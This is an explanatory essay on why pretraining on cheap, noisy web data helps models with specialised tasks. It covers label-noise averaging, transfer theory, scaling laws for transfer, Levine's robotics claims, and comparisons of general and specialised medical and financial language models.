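# Pretraining on weakly labelled web data as a foundation for specialised tasks, in language and beyond

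## The claim and how it can be tested

Pretraining is the first, broad stage of training a machine-learning model, before developers choose the model's final job. It uses plentiful, cheap material such as web pages, captioned photographs and subtitled speech. A second, much smaller stage then adapts the model to one job. Today's chatbots are built this way, and since about 2023 several companies have tried to build the control software of robots in the same way. They reason that a model trained on a wide range of material in the first stage needs very few examples of the job in the second.

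### Labels, pretraining and transfer

A shop might want a program to sort its incoming email into orders, complaints and questions. The usual kind of model consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes gradually so that the model's answers match the right ones more often. The right answer attached to an example is its *label*, such as the tag "complaint" that a clerk gives an email after reading it. Labels made this way are accurate and fit the job exactly, but each one takes up some of the clerk's time.

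A *weak label* is a training signal that comes with the data or costs little to produce, is often noisy, and was not made for the final task. One example is the star rating beside an online review. Customers have left millions of these, none of them for use on the shop's email, and some people give a product five stars and then complain about it in the review. The next word of a sentence is also a weak label, and one of the cheapest, because the text already contains it. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a long survey from Stanford University, use the term self-supervised learning for training that takes its answers from the raw data. Their example is a model that must fill the gap in "I like ___ sprouts". They also give the economic reason for this kind of training. Researchers had pretrained image models on hand-annotated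 photographs for at least a decade, but the price of annotation limited how far they could take the method.

*Pretraining* is general training on such material before the model is trained for a specific task. *Fine-tuning* then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples from the target task, called the *task data*, such as 500 emails that the clerk has tagged. *Transfer* is any improvement on one task that comes from training on other data, as when a person who can drive a car needs only an afternoon to get used to a van.

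*Zero-shot* use requires no task data. The shop's developer types "Is this an order, a complaint or a question?", pastes in an email and uses the answer, though nobody has shown the model any tagged examples. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates this ability to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 was the first model to handle jobs as different as translation and trivia questions without separate training for each.

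### Levine's claim

Sergey Levine, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, is a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose models for controlling robots. In March 2026 he argued on a podcast, Invest Like the Best's *Sergey Levine* (2026), that robotics should aim for full generality, because models that learn across many robots, places and tasks may scale better than narrow specialists. His precedent is language. General language models displaced the systems that engineers had built for single applications because they could use much broader data, and he expects the same of robot models that understand physical interaction. (Patrick O'Shaughnessy, who hosts Invest Like the Best, is an investor in the company.)

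In another interview, The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine*, Levine argued that someone with a particular problem should train a more general model on data from many problems. If they do it right, he said, that model will outperform one trained only for their problem. For example, those who want automatic translation should build a language model that handles all language tasks and then use it to translate. Levine admits that the advice sounds odd for robots, where it means a firm that wants to automate a warehouse should collect recordings of robots putting away silverware in kitchens. The kitchen data is supposed to help with edge cases, the strange situations that turn up even in a warehouse.

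Physical Intelligence built its early robot models on Gemma, Google's open language model, adding one part that takes in images and another that produces movements. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Levine told Patel that the part pretrained on web text and pictures supplies somewhat abstract prior knowledge, such as what the objects in an image are and roughly where they are. He said the main benefit of recent AI for robotics is "the ability to leverage prior knowledge". He gave the example of a slippery-floor sign, where a current model can make a reasonable guess at what happens to a person who ignores the warning, which no self-driving car could do in 2009.

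The general idea predates Levine's version. Bommasani and colleagues coined the name *foundation model* in 2021 for any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. In their account, transfer makes such models possible and scale makes them powerful. They were more cautious than Levine in explaining this. They put "knowledge" in quotation marks when describing what passes from one task to another, and wrote that the field lacked a clear understanding of how these models work. Levine extends the idea to physical skills. He also makes a stronger claim, since a model can adapt to many tasks and still perform worse than a good specialist on each.

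His claim also extends beyond web data. Breadth can come from web pages and photographs, or from many robots doing many different things, and the robot data is far scarcer. He also has a commercial interest in the claim. In October 2026 his company began offering outside developers access to its models through a beta service that lets them upload their own recordings, fine-tune a model and run it on their robots. The announcement, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), asserts that general models substantially reduce the data and effort that a new task, environment or robot requires.

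### Three claims in one

Levine's argument runs together three statements, and any of them could be false while another is true.

*Pretraining cuts the task data needed.* This is the most modest of these claims and the easiest to test, and it does not promise zero-shot success. Levine told The Peterman Post that when a model is used on a robot it has never controlled, the main test is whether developers need less experience from that robot, because good performance still generally requires some.

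*The gain grows with the scale of pretraining.* To test this, researchers need models that differ only in the amount of pretraining data, perhaps one, ten and a hundred units. They give each model the same task data. If the results lie on a smooth curve, they can fit a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts performance from the amount of data, the size of the model or the computation. They have to measure performance on the final task, because a model can keep getting better at predicting the next word without getting better at sorting the shop's email.

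It is less obvious what should count as more data. Levine gave the example of a robot arm on a car assembly line that makes a million welds a month. Training on all of them, he said, is unlikely to yield anything more capable than a robot that welds cars. A series that adds only volume could therefore give the opposite answer to one that adds variety, so a report should state which it used. Levine also said that robotics has not yet reached predictable scaling, because the techniques are still changing and the scaling properties change with them. This part of the claim is therefore still largely a forecast for robots.

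It is hardest to establish that pretraining helps by giving the model general knowledge of the world, because it can also help for other reasons. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, and some random starting points are easier to train from than others. Pretrained weights might help merely because their sizes fall in a range that makes training easier.

*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) separates these effects in a study of whether models pretrained on ordinary photographs do better on medical images. It compares three starting points: the pretrained weights, random weights with the same statistics as the pretrained ones, and ordinary random weights. The second set has the convenient sizes of the pretrained weights but nothing learned in pretraining, so the gap between it and ordinary random weights measures the benefit of the statistics alone.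 Any further gain from the pretrained weights comes from features, the patterns that the model learned to detect during pretraining.

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) cuts the target task's images into blocks and shuffles them, which destroys the objects in each image but leaves its low-level pixel statistics unchanged. Any benefit of pretraining that remains after the shuffle cannot depend on recognising objects such as dogs or chairs. An older technique, which appears in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), is to copy some layers of a pretrained network into a new one and freeze them, so that the remaining layers must work with the features the copied layers detect. This test can mislead because neighbouring layers adapt to one another during training. Separating them can make the new network perform badly even if the copied features are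 good.

All this can show that a model reuses something it learned, but not that what it reuses is knowledge of the world. An edge detector is reusable, for example, but it doesn't help a robot predict whether a glass will break. The model may also be recalling a close match from its training data. Levine often describes a laundry-folding robot that accidentally took two shirts from the bin, put one back and folded the other. He told Patel that this was an emergent capability, a skill that nobody had deliberately taught. He also told The Peterman Post that, with some detective work, one can trace the behaviour to a piece of training data. Both descriptions may be right, since much of what he means by generalisation is recombining old pieces for a new occasion. But the anecdote doesn't show whether the robot was recombining what it had learned or recalling a close match.

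The saving should extend to tasks that nobody had in mind during pretraining if it comes from general knowledge, but there is much less reason to expect this if it comes from convenient starting weights or from chance overlap between the pretraining data and the task data.

### The from-scratch comparison

To test the first part of the claim, researchers train two models of the same design on the same task data, but pretrain only one of them. The other is the *from-scratch baseline*. They evaluate both models in the same way, and the difference between the scores is what pretraining added.

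For the shop, that would mean training both copies on the clerk's 500 emails and scoring them on a thousand new ones. Suppose the pretrained copy sorts 90 per cent correctly and the baseline 72 per cent. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* uses a relative measure, the accuracy with pretraining minus the accuracy without, divided by the accuracy with. Here that is (90 − 72) / 90, or 20 per cent.

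To find out how much data pretraining saves, the developer has to repeat the exercise with 50, 500 and 5,000 emails and see how many each copy needs to reach the same score. If the baseline needs 5,000 emails to match the pretrained copy's score with 500, pretraining has saved nine-tenths of the clerk's work. A comparison at a single size can also mislead, because a large lead at 50 emails may disappear at 5,000.

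Scoring robot models is laborious and noisy because someone has to set up each trial and watch it. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, examines how much pretraining contributes to the success of general robot models, which had been unclear. The team used the same model design throughout. They pretrained on roughly 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations and, for comparison, trained a separate model from scratch on each test task alone. They ran real-world trials blind and in random order, with matched starting conditions, to keep evaluators' hopes for one model from biasing the results. They aimed for tasks that the models would complete about half the time, because a test can't distinguish two models that both always succeed or both always fail. They also included tasks that were absent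 from the pretraining data, which matter most for a claim about new tasks.

The team ran 50 trials for each task, model and condition on real robots, and generally 200 in simulation. At a true success rate of one half, chance alone typically moves the score of a 50-trial run by about seven percentage points either way, so a ten-point gap between two such runs could easily be luck. The team therefore tested whether each gap was statistically significant and also pooled results across tasks. Their error estimates cover chance variation between trials but not between training runs, so a second training run of the same model might have given somewhat different results.

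In studies of this type, a model trained "from scratch" may still contain pretrained parts. For example, a robot model may learn its movements without pretraining but process images with a component pretrained on web photographs. Such a baseline is fair for measuring the value of broad robot data, but it would understate the value of web data, because both models in the comparison already benefit from it.

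By comparison, a contest between two companies' finished models reveals little about pretraining. The models differ in design, size, task data, robot hardware and the skill of the people who tuned them, as well as in pretraining data, and any of these could explain why one wins. A demonstration by one company is even weaker evidence. Physical Intelligence reports that Almond, a robot maker, had its machine smoothing parts for its own assembly after four days of work with the new service. Whether four days is quick depends on how long the same team would have needed with the same model without pretraining, which a video cannot show. Levine himself warned The Peterman Post that generalisation shows across many trials and is hard to see in one.

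A project that Sergey Levine describes in Heater (2026), *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, falls somewhere in between. About a year before Physical Intelligence was founded, he and his colleagues asked 33 other robotics laboratories to donate their recordings, trained one model on the pooled data and sent it back to several of the labs, which compared it with their own systems on their own tasks. Levine calls the outcome "a big part of the impetus" for founding the company. The design has real strengths, because the labs judged the results themselves and had spent a long time tuning their own systems. But as Levine describes it, the shared model could differ from a lab's own in its architecture as well as its data. To isolate the effect of the pooled data, one would train each lab's own design twice, once on the lab's recordings alone and once with everyone else's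 added.

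## Why noisy and incidental labels can teach general knowledge

Comparison with a model trained from scratch can show that pretraining helped, but not why careless labels made for another purpose would help. Part of the explanation is statistical, because a large enough set of bad labels can still contain a clear signal. The rest depends on how much different tasks have in common.

### Errors that cancel

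Suppose visitors to a website have given each of a million photographs one of 1,000 tags, and only 30 per cent of the tags are right. If the errors spread evenly over the 999 other tags, each wrong tag appears on about 0.07 per cent of the pictures of any one thing. A picture of a lynx is then about 428 times as likely to be tagged "lynx" as "teapot". A model that predicts these tags as well as possible will therefore rank "lynx" first for this picture, even though most of its training tags are wrong.

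In training, each example pushes the model's weights slightly towards its own label. Because wrong labels push in many directions, their effects roughly cancel, while those of correct labels add up. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested this in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) by adding randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for every clean one, a network still identified over 90 per cent of new handwritten digits correctly. One random label in ten is right by chance, so 11 of every 101 training labels were correct, against 10 for each wrong digit. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs in a thousand categories, a network trained with five random labels per clean one had the right category among its top five guesses 70 per cent of the time.

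Noisier labels require more data. Reaching 90 per cent accuracy on the digits took 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. Including the random labels, the training set grew from 22,000 images to 510,000. Clean labels always did better than the same number of noisy ones, so noisy labels make sense only where they are very cheap.

Averaging fails when the errors favour the same wrong label. If 30 per cent of the lynx pictures are tagged "lynx" and 40 per cent are tagged "cat", the model learns to answer "cat", and another ten million photographs from the same visitors will only strengthen that answer. Rolnick and colleagues tested this by skewing the bad labels towards particular wrong digits. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until the most common wrong digit was about as frequent as the right one.

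Assuming that label errors depend on a picture's category but never on the picture itself is probably too optimistic for web data. People are more likely to mislabel a blurred photo of a lynx than a sharp one. *Label Noise* (2024), a review of the theory, treats noise that depends on the input as the most general case. Theorists have mostly studied such noise in problems with only two categories, whereas a learner can ignore evenly spread noise and still reach the right answer.

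Consistent labelling mistakes do less harm in pretraining than in a finished product. If visitors always swapped the names "lynx" and "bobcat", the model would still learn to tell the animals apart, and fine-tuning on a few correct examples would fix the names. If they called both animals "cat", the tags would not train the model to distinguish them.

Averaging also needs repetition. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied arbitrary facts, such as a private person's birthday, that a model cannot work out from the rest of its data. They proved that a language model whose probabilities match the statistics of its training text must get such facts wrong at a certain rate, usually those that appear only once. They found no statistical reason for the same failure on facts that recur, or on systematic ones such as arithmetic. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*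 (2025) adds that a model would make errors even if its training text had none. Weak labels should therefore be much better at teaching what many examples share than at teaching single details.

### Features that many tasks share

None of this explains why learning to predict photo tags or missing words should help a model with a different task. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) analyses a simple setting in which learning some tasks does help with others. Every task in this setting has two steps. A function shared by all tasks turns the input, a list of *d* numbers, into a much shorter list of *k* features. A second function, different for each task, combines those features into an answer.

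For the shop's email, the input might be the counts of 10,000 different words, so *d* = 10,000. Suppose everything the shop could want to know depends on 50 features, such as how angry the writer sounds or whether the email mentions a payment, so *k* = 50. A developer who already has the features needs to estimate 50 weights to pick out complaints, rather than the 10,000 needed when starting from scratch.

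In the simplest version of the model, where both steps are linear, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that with known features the avoidable part of the error on the new task shrinks roughly as √(*k*/*m*), where *m* is the number of target examples. The usual guarantee without pretraining shrinks as √(*d*/*m*). With *k* = 50 and *d* = 10,000, reaching the same error therefore takes 200 times as many examples without the features. If all constants are set to one, an error of 0.1 takes 5,000 labelled emails with the features and a million without them. These absolute numbers mean little because the formulas leave out constants and logarithms. The ratio compares two guarantees, so it could also differ from the ratio measured in practice.

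The features themselves have to come from somewhere, and this is where the cheap data goes. If pretraining covers *t* tasks with *n* examples each, the guarantee has a further term:

(1/ν) × (√(*dk*²/*nt*) + √(*k*/*n*))

Here *dk*² is 25 million, so this part of the error becomes small only when the pretraining set is many times larger than 25 million examples. Having a clerk label that many emails to avoid labelling a million would make no sense, so pretraining is worthwhile here only because weak labels cost almost nothing.

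ν measures how well the pretraining tasks cover the features. If a thousand tasks all concern the writer's mood, the model learns nothing about payments, ν falls to zero, and the guarantee fails however much data there is. In the linear case, covering 50 features takes at least 50 sufficiently different tasks. Once the tasks cover the features, the error falls as the total number of examples grows. An earlier theory by other researchers had allowed improvement only from adding tasks.

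The model simplifies real projects. It assumes that the inputs of all tasks come from the same distribution, whereas web pages don't look like the shop's email. It also assumes that the network can represent the true features and that training finds the best fit. It keeps the features fixed while the network learns the new task, and Tripuraneni and colleagues left fine-tuning to later work. This omission matters because fine-tuning can fail to build on a shared feature that a model already has. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes models that formed a common representation of cities from several geographic tasks. When the researchers taught them about cities in an invented Atlantis through the distance task alone, the models could use the new cities only for distances. Fine-tuning on angles, however, carried over to the other tasks.

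Pretraining can do harm when the two tasks' features overlap poorly. *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons* (2021) finds that, for pairs of very simple networks, transfer switches sharply from harmful to helpful as the two tasks become more alike. *Features are fate* (2024) proves that, in deep linear networks, strong feature overlap makes pretraining better than starting from scratch, especially when there are few target examples.

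The 2020 model also limits the gain from pretraining, because once the features are known, a new task still needs enough examples to fit its 50 weights. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, argue that existing theory had not explained why larger pretrained models keep reducing the number of examples a new task needs. In their framework, modelled on methods that adjust only a small part of a pretrained network, a better pretrained model provably needs fewer. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for growing pretraining data, using a method that chooses features to make the remaining problem as simple as possible in the worst pretraining domain. The right number of features is also unsettled, and *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) works out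 when a later task benefits from a short list of features and when it needs a long, detailed one. These results make a growing gain plausible, but each proof holds for its own idealised procedure, so whether the gain grows in a given field has to be measured.

### Next-word prediction as many tasks

In pretraining, predicting the next word gives a language model the many different tasks that the theory requires, because the knowledge needed changes from sentence to sentence. Wei's blog post *Some intuitions about large language models* gives examples. Choosing "Copenhagen" over "London" after "The capital of Denmark is" requires knowing a fact. Choosing between "good" and "bad" after a sentence about laughing all through a film requires judging sentiment, and completing "3 + 8 + 4 =" requires arithmetic. Wei treats the model's overall prediction error as a weighted average over a huge number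 of such tasks, some of which improve early and others much later.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, makes the argument more formally. It points out that a translation exercise can be a single line of text containing an instruction, an English sentence and its French version. Predicting the French words in that line is the translation task, so a model that predicted all text perfectly would also translate perfectly. Web pages contain unplanned examples of translation. In their collection of about eight million pages, the team found, for instance, a man's remark that he hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". In their preliminary experiments, however, models learned tasks this way much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

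Zhao, Chen and Du (2022), in *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training*, connect this to the mathematical theory of shared features, which requires more tasks than the model has features. The language models they considered typically have 768 to 2,048 features, but language pretraining has only one task or a handful. They show that the possible answers can serve as the tasks. A model that fills in missing words chooses among about 30,000 words and word fragments, each with its own weighting of the features. If those weightings vary enough to cover every feature, one prediction task gives the same kind of guarantee as many tasks.

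Wang (2026) proves in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* that a model which predicts words accurately must place two words close together in its internal space when they occur in similar contexts, which is a rough stand-in for similarity of meaning. The distance between contexts runs from 0 to 1, and the margin of error is about √(ε/*p*), where ε is the model's average prediction error and *p* is the frequency of the rarer word. With ε at 0.00001, the margin is 0.03 for a word that makes up one per cent of the text. For a word that turns up once in 100,000, the margin is 1, the whole scale, so the proof guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes practically unlimited text. Still, it gives a reason why a signal as easy to obtain as the next word would organise a model by meaning. Experiments with orbits and board games address the harder question of whether a model also learns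 how the things that words describe behave.

### Two predictions

This mechanism works only if the pretraining data varies enough to cover the factors that the target task depends on, and if its inputs and outputs resemble the target's closely enough for the learned features to apply.

Variety should matter more than volume, at least once there is enough data to average out the noise, because more examples of a task the model has already learned teach it no new features. Variety can also determine what kind of solution a model finds. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on many small regression problems, each of which involved fitting a line to data. With too few kinds of problem, the models behaved as if they were picking the best match from a memorised list. Above a threshold of variety, they came close to the general procedure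 that solves any such problem.

In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of variety by pretraining small networks on chosen sets of integer arithmetic tasks. They then gave each network 20 examples of a new task, finding the number before a given one. A network with no pretraining got 0 per cent right, one pretrained on four tasks got 0.3 per cent, and one pretrained on eight tasks got 72 per cent.

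The eight tasks happened to include finding the number *after* a given one. Without that task the score fell to 17 per cent, and with sixteen tasks, including that one, it was only 21 per cent. Every network had the same number of training steps, so the one trained on sixteen tasks had less practice on each. Doubling its steps raised the score to 36 per cent, still half that of the network trained on eight. The results varied considerably between three training runs, but they suggest that variety helps mainly by making the mixture more likely to include a relevant task.

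"Variety" can also mean either more tasks of one kind or more kinds of task, as *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) notes. *MESA* (2026), a test suite for robot models, includes an experiment close to the first sense. Its researchers added ten demonstrations from each of 736 extra tasks, which used the same verbs as the main training tasks with different objects. This brought no consistent improvement. The score on one test of spatial generalisation rose from 42 to 54 per cent, but the gain did not recur elsewhere. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) gives more favourable evidence from language. A model that saw a large and varied set of reasoning examples in pretraining scored about nine points higher on average than one that saw a smaller, narrower set, and adding the narrow set to the large one gave little further gain. However, the main comparison changed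 size and variety together, so their effects cannot be separated.

*Knowledge that never appears in the pretraining data should not transfer.* A web video of someone opening a jar shows the hand and the lid, but not how hard the fingers press or what motor commands would make a robot do the same. Pretraining on such videos might teach a model what a loosened lid looks like, but the grip force and motor commands would have to come from robot data. *Walrus* (2025), which presents a model that simulates fluids and other continuous materials, reports a similar pattern in physics. A smaller version of the model was pretrained only on two-dimensional simulations, then fine-tuned on three-dimensional ones. The pretraining helped slightly over training from scratch when three-dimensional data was extremely scarce, but became a hindrance as that data grew. A version that had seen three-dimensional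 data in pretraining did far better.

### Other ways to get the same gain

Pretraining could also help without teaching anything general, by giving training a better place to start. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, using networks that read handwritten digits and were pretrained on the images without labels. Like the later study of medical images, they first tried random weights that matched the pretrained ones in size. The size of the weights explained little of the benefit. In networks with two hidden layers, the error rate was 1.77 per cent with ordinary random weights, 1.69 per cent with matched ones and 1.37 per cent with pretraining.

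The deeper pretrained networks generally did not fit their training examples better, as they should have if pretraining merely made optimisation easier. At the same level of training error, they made fewer mistakes on new digits than networks without pretraining, so Erhan and colleagues concluded that pretraining acts mainly as a *regulariser*, a constraint that guides training towards solutions that work well on new data. When they then trained on a practically endless supply of generated digits, the advantage of pretraining persisted. The pretrained network was also better on the ten million images it had trained on, which does look like easier optimisation. Both effects seem real, and they can occur together with useful features.

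Pretraining may help by providing a generally better starting point or by teaching features that the target task shares. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the content of pretraining while keeping its amount the same. A generally better starting point should help on almost any target, whereas shared features should help only where the content is relevant. Researchers also need to control fine-tuning settings, which can change the measured benefit. In a second set of experiments, on reorderings of lists of numbers, Meng and colleagues found that pretraining improved performance by about 12 percentage points at one learning rate (the size of each training step) and only 3 at another.

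The remaining alternative explanation is overlap, because the test examples, or very similar ones, may already be in the pretraining data. Radford and colleagues removed all Wikipedia pages from their collection partly for this reason. They still found that the web text included *The Jungle Book*, which is in the test portion of a children's reading benchmark, and they reported results on a different portion. With text, researchers can search for matching strings and test again without the matches. It is much harder to decide when one photograph or robot movement counts as a copy of another, and Meng's arithmetic experiment shows how unclear the distinction between a copy and a new case can be. A network that has learned to add one and then needs only 20 examples to learn to subtract one has transferred something, but the two tasks are so similar that the result is weak evidence about transfer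 to distant tasks.

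## Text: general language models against systems built for one field

Levine's precedent is language, where the controlled evidence begins in 2018 with GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a network to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it separately for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. It beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets, including results from models designed specifically for the task.

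### With and without pretraining

For eight of the tasks, Radford and colleagues also trained the same network from scratch. The average score was 74.7 with pretraining and 59.9 without, but the gain varied widely, even between tasks with little training data. On a task that rates how similar two sentences are, with about 5,700 training examples, pretraining raised the score from 30.9 to 82.0. On an inference test with 2,490 examples, it raised accuracy only from 53.8 to 56.0 per cent, where guessing gets about half right. An earlier system trained on several tasks at once had reached 61.7 per cent on that test.

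The benefit also came from more than word meanings. Copying only the pretrained representations of single words helped, and copying each additional layer improved results further, by up to nine points on one inference dataset.

GPT-1 still needed fine-tuning on thousands of examples for each task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and could take its examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. With 32 examples of each task, it averaged about 72 on SuperGLUE, a set of difficult reading tests. BERT-Large, an older Google model fine-tuned on the full task data, scored 69, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89. A general model given a few examples could therefore match a good specialised system from two years earlier, but not the best one available in 2020.

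### Measuring pretraining in task data

Scores like these do not show how much task data pretraining saves. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the saving for models learning to predict code in the programming language Python. They trained models of many sizes on Python from scratch. They pretrained others of the same sizes on 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia, and fine-tuned these on varying amounts of Python. Then they worked out how much Python a from-scratch model would have needed to match each pretrained one. Where Python was scarce, a single formula fitted the results:

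D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_T is the *effective data transferred*, the number of extra characters of Python that a model of the same size trained from scratch would need to match the fine-tuned model's prediction error. D_F is the number of characters of Python in the fine-tuning set. N is the number of weights in the model, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The team fitted the constants k, α and β to its results. For transfer from English text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. This k is unrelated to the number of features in the theory of transfer.

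For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, perhaps 10,000 lines of code, (D_F)^α is 9.68 and N^β is 774, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.68 × 774, or about 142 million characters. Pretraining on English was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the developer had. Hernandez and colleagues read a ratio of about 1,000 directly off the training curves for the same case, so the formula is off by a factor of two here.

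With these exponents, ten times as much fine-tuning data multiplies D_T by only 1.5, so in this example the ratio falls from 475 to about 72. Ten times as many weights multiplies D_T by 2.4. When the team held a small Python dataset fixed and enlarged the model, the pretrained models kept improving but the ones trained from scratch stopped.

That supports the claim that the gain grows with scale, but only for the size of the model, because the team never varied the amount of English text. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a formula that includes the amount of pretraining:

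L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

L is the error on the target task, p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E is the error that no amount of data removes. A, α and β are again fitted constants, with their own values. G is the *transfer gap* between the two kinds of data. As p grows, A × p^−α shrinks towards zero but G stays the same, so beyond some point more pretraining hardly helps, and reducing the error much further takes more fine-tuning examples.

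English web pages contain some Python, so a model's gain on Python could come from code it had already seen rather than from transfer. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well on Python as if 0.3 per cent of their pretraining text had been Python. Hernandez and colleagues therefore mixed in that much Python. If hidden code had explained the original result, the effective data should have doubled. It rose 4.5 times, which suggests that the original text contained much less than 0.3 per cent Python and that most of the gain was transfer. Python code does contain some English, though, in its comments and names.

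Two other results favour data from the target field. Replacing half of the English with code in other programming languages raised D_T to about 545 million characters in the example above, a smaller increase than the team expected. Before the experiments, their best guess had been that it would increase what a model gets from a few examples more than tenfold. Also, with more than 100 million characters of Python, models with about a million weights did better when trained from scratch, and the pretrained ones could not catch up even with far more data than a model of that size can use. Hernandez and colleagues call this *ossification*. They did little tuning to prevent it, and larger models may behave differently.

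They also extended the formula to a model of GPT-3's size. They estimated that, with almost no Python to learn from, such a model would match one trained from scratch on 370 million characters, and that 300 characters of examples would multiply that figure by 2.8. They acknowledge that the estimate is speculative. It extrapolates the fit by two orders of magnitude in model size and five in data, and it treats examples in a prompt as if the model had trained on them.

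### Finance and medicine in 2023

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg built its own language model, BloombergGPT, which had 50 billion weights. About half of its training text came from financial documents the company had collected over many years. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared its published scores with those of OpenAI's models. On questions that require arithmetic on figures from company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76 per cent correctly with no examples in the prompt, compared with about 43 per cent for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and companies in financial text.

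In medicine, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model tuned for the field, scored 86.5 per cent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft reached 90.2 per cent with GPT-4, using only prompts and no medical fine-tuning. Their method, Medprompt, picked suitable worked examples for each question, had GPT-4 write out its reasoning, and pooled its answers over several shufflings of the options, according to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*.

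These comparisons don't show that data from the field no longer matters. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data, and a model trained on that much of the web has presumably read a great deal of finance and medicine. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) includes a better-matched comparison, among open models of similar size. Those with medical fine-tuning consistently beat the general ones on the reasoning datasets. GPT-4 still beat every other language model in the test, medical or general, so the extra training did not make up for a much weaker starting model. However, GPT-4 was far behind the best specialised system at finding the names of diseases in text, scoring 71.3 against 90.0.

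### Clinical and legal tools in 2025 and 2026

The specialised products that doctors and lawyers use today are built around language models. Their makers add material from the field, a search engine over trusted documents, or both. These products and general chatbots both benefit from broad pretraining, so comparing them tests whether the additions improve results more than a stronger general model does.

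In June 2026 researchers from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, and the University of Texas at Austin published a comparison of general and clinical AI systems in *Nature Medicine*. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, they tested three general models against two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. On 500 MedQA questions the general models scored between 90.2 and 97.4 per cent, and the clinical tools 89.6 and 88.4. On 500 items from HealthBench, which measures agreement with expert clinicians, the general models scored 77 to 88 points and the clinical tools 61 to 63. Twelve clinicians also graded answers to 100 real queries that doctors had put to a language model, without knowing which system had written each answer. They graded the general models higher than the clinical tools, which did about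 as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search.

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the study. The company objected that the general models may have trained on the benchmark questions and their answers, a concern the journal's reviewers had also raised. It also alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and had not disclosed this. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests as the rules required. Two outside experts told Spichak that the round with real queries was the most convincing part of the study. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, thought that clinicians' grades might still favour the general models for their fluency.

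A second study that summer found the opposite. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 practising doctors compare pairs of anonymous answers to 620 real questions, matched to each doctor's specialty. Each system's *win difference* was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. GPT-5.5's low score is probably partly due to length, because its answer was usually the shorter of the two and the doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

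OpenEvidence ran this survey and paid the doctors, although the researchers did not work for the company and had fixed the analysis in advance. Only 149 of the 12,000 doctors it emailed finished the evaluation. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, whereas Feng and colleagues note that the NYU queries came from a hospital version of ChatGPT. In each study, the kind of system that had originally received the questions won. Doctors may well ask different tools different questions, so both results could be right for the questions they used. OpenEvidence also led on 187 questions from HealthBench, but by a smaller margin of +14.1.

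Feng and colleagues also had the three general models grade the same pairs of answers. The models generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its overall rankings tended to conflict with the doctors'. This weakens the NYU study's HealthBench result, which relied on a panel of AI models as graders. MedQA can no longer separate the leading systems. Bruce reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (2026) that OpenEvidence's Darwin model got every question right in September. Exam scores are also a poor guide to performance in routine work. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites a test of 95 language models on 87 tasks from real clinical data, in which even the strongest models were unreliable.

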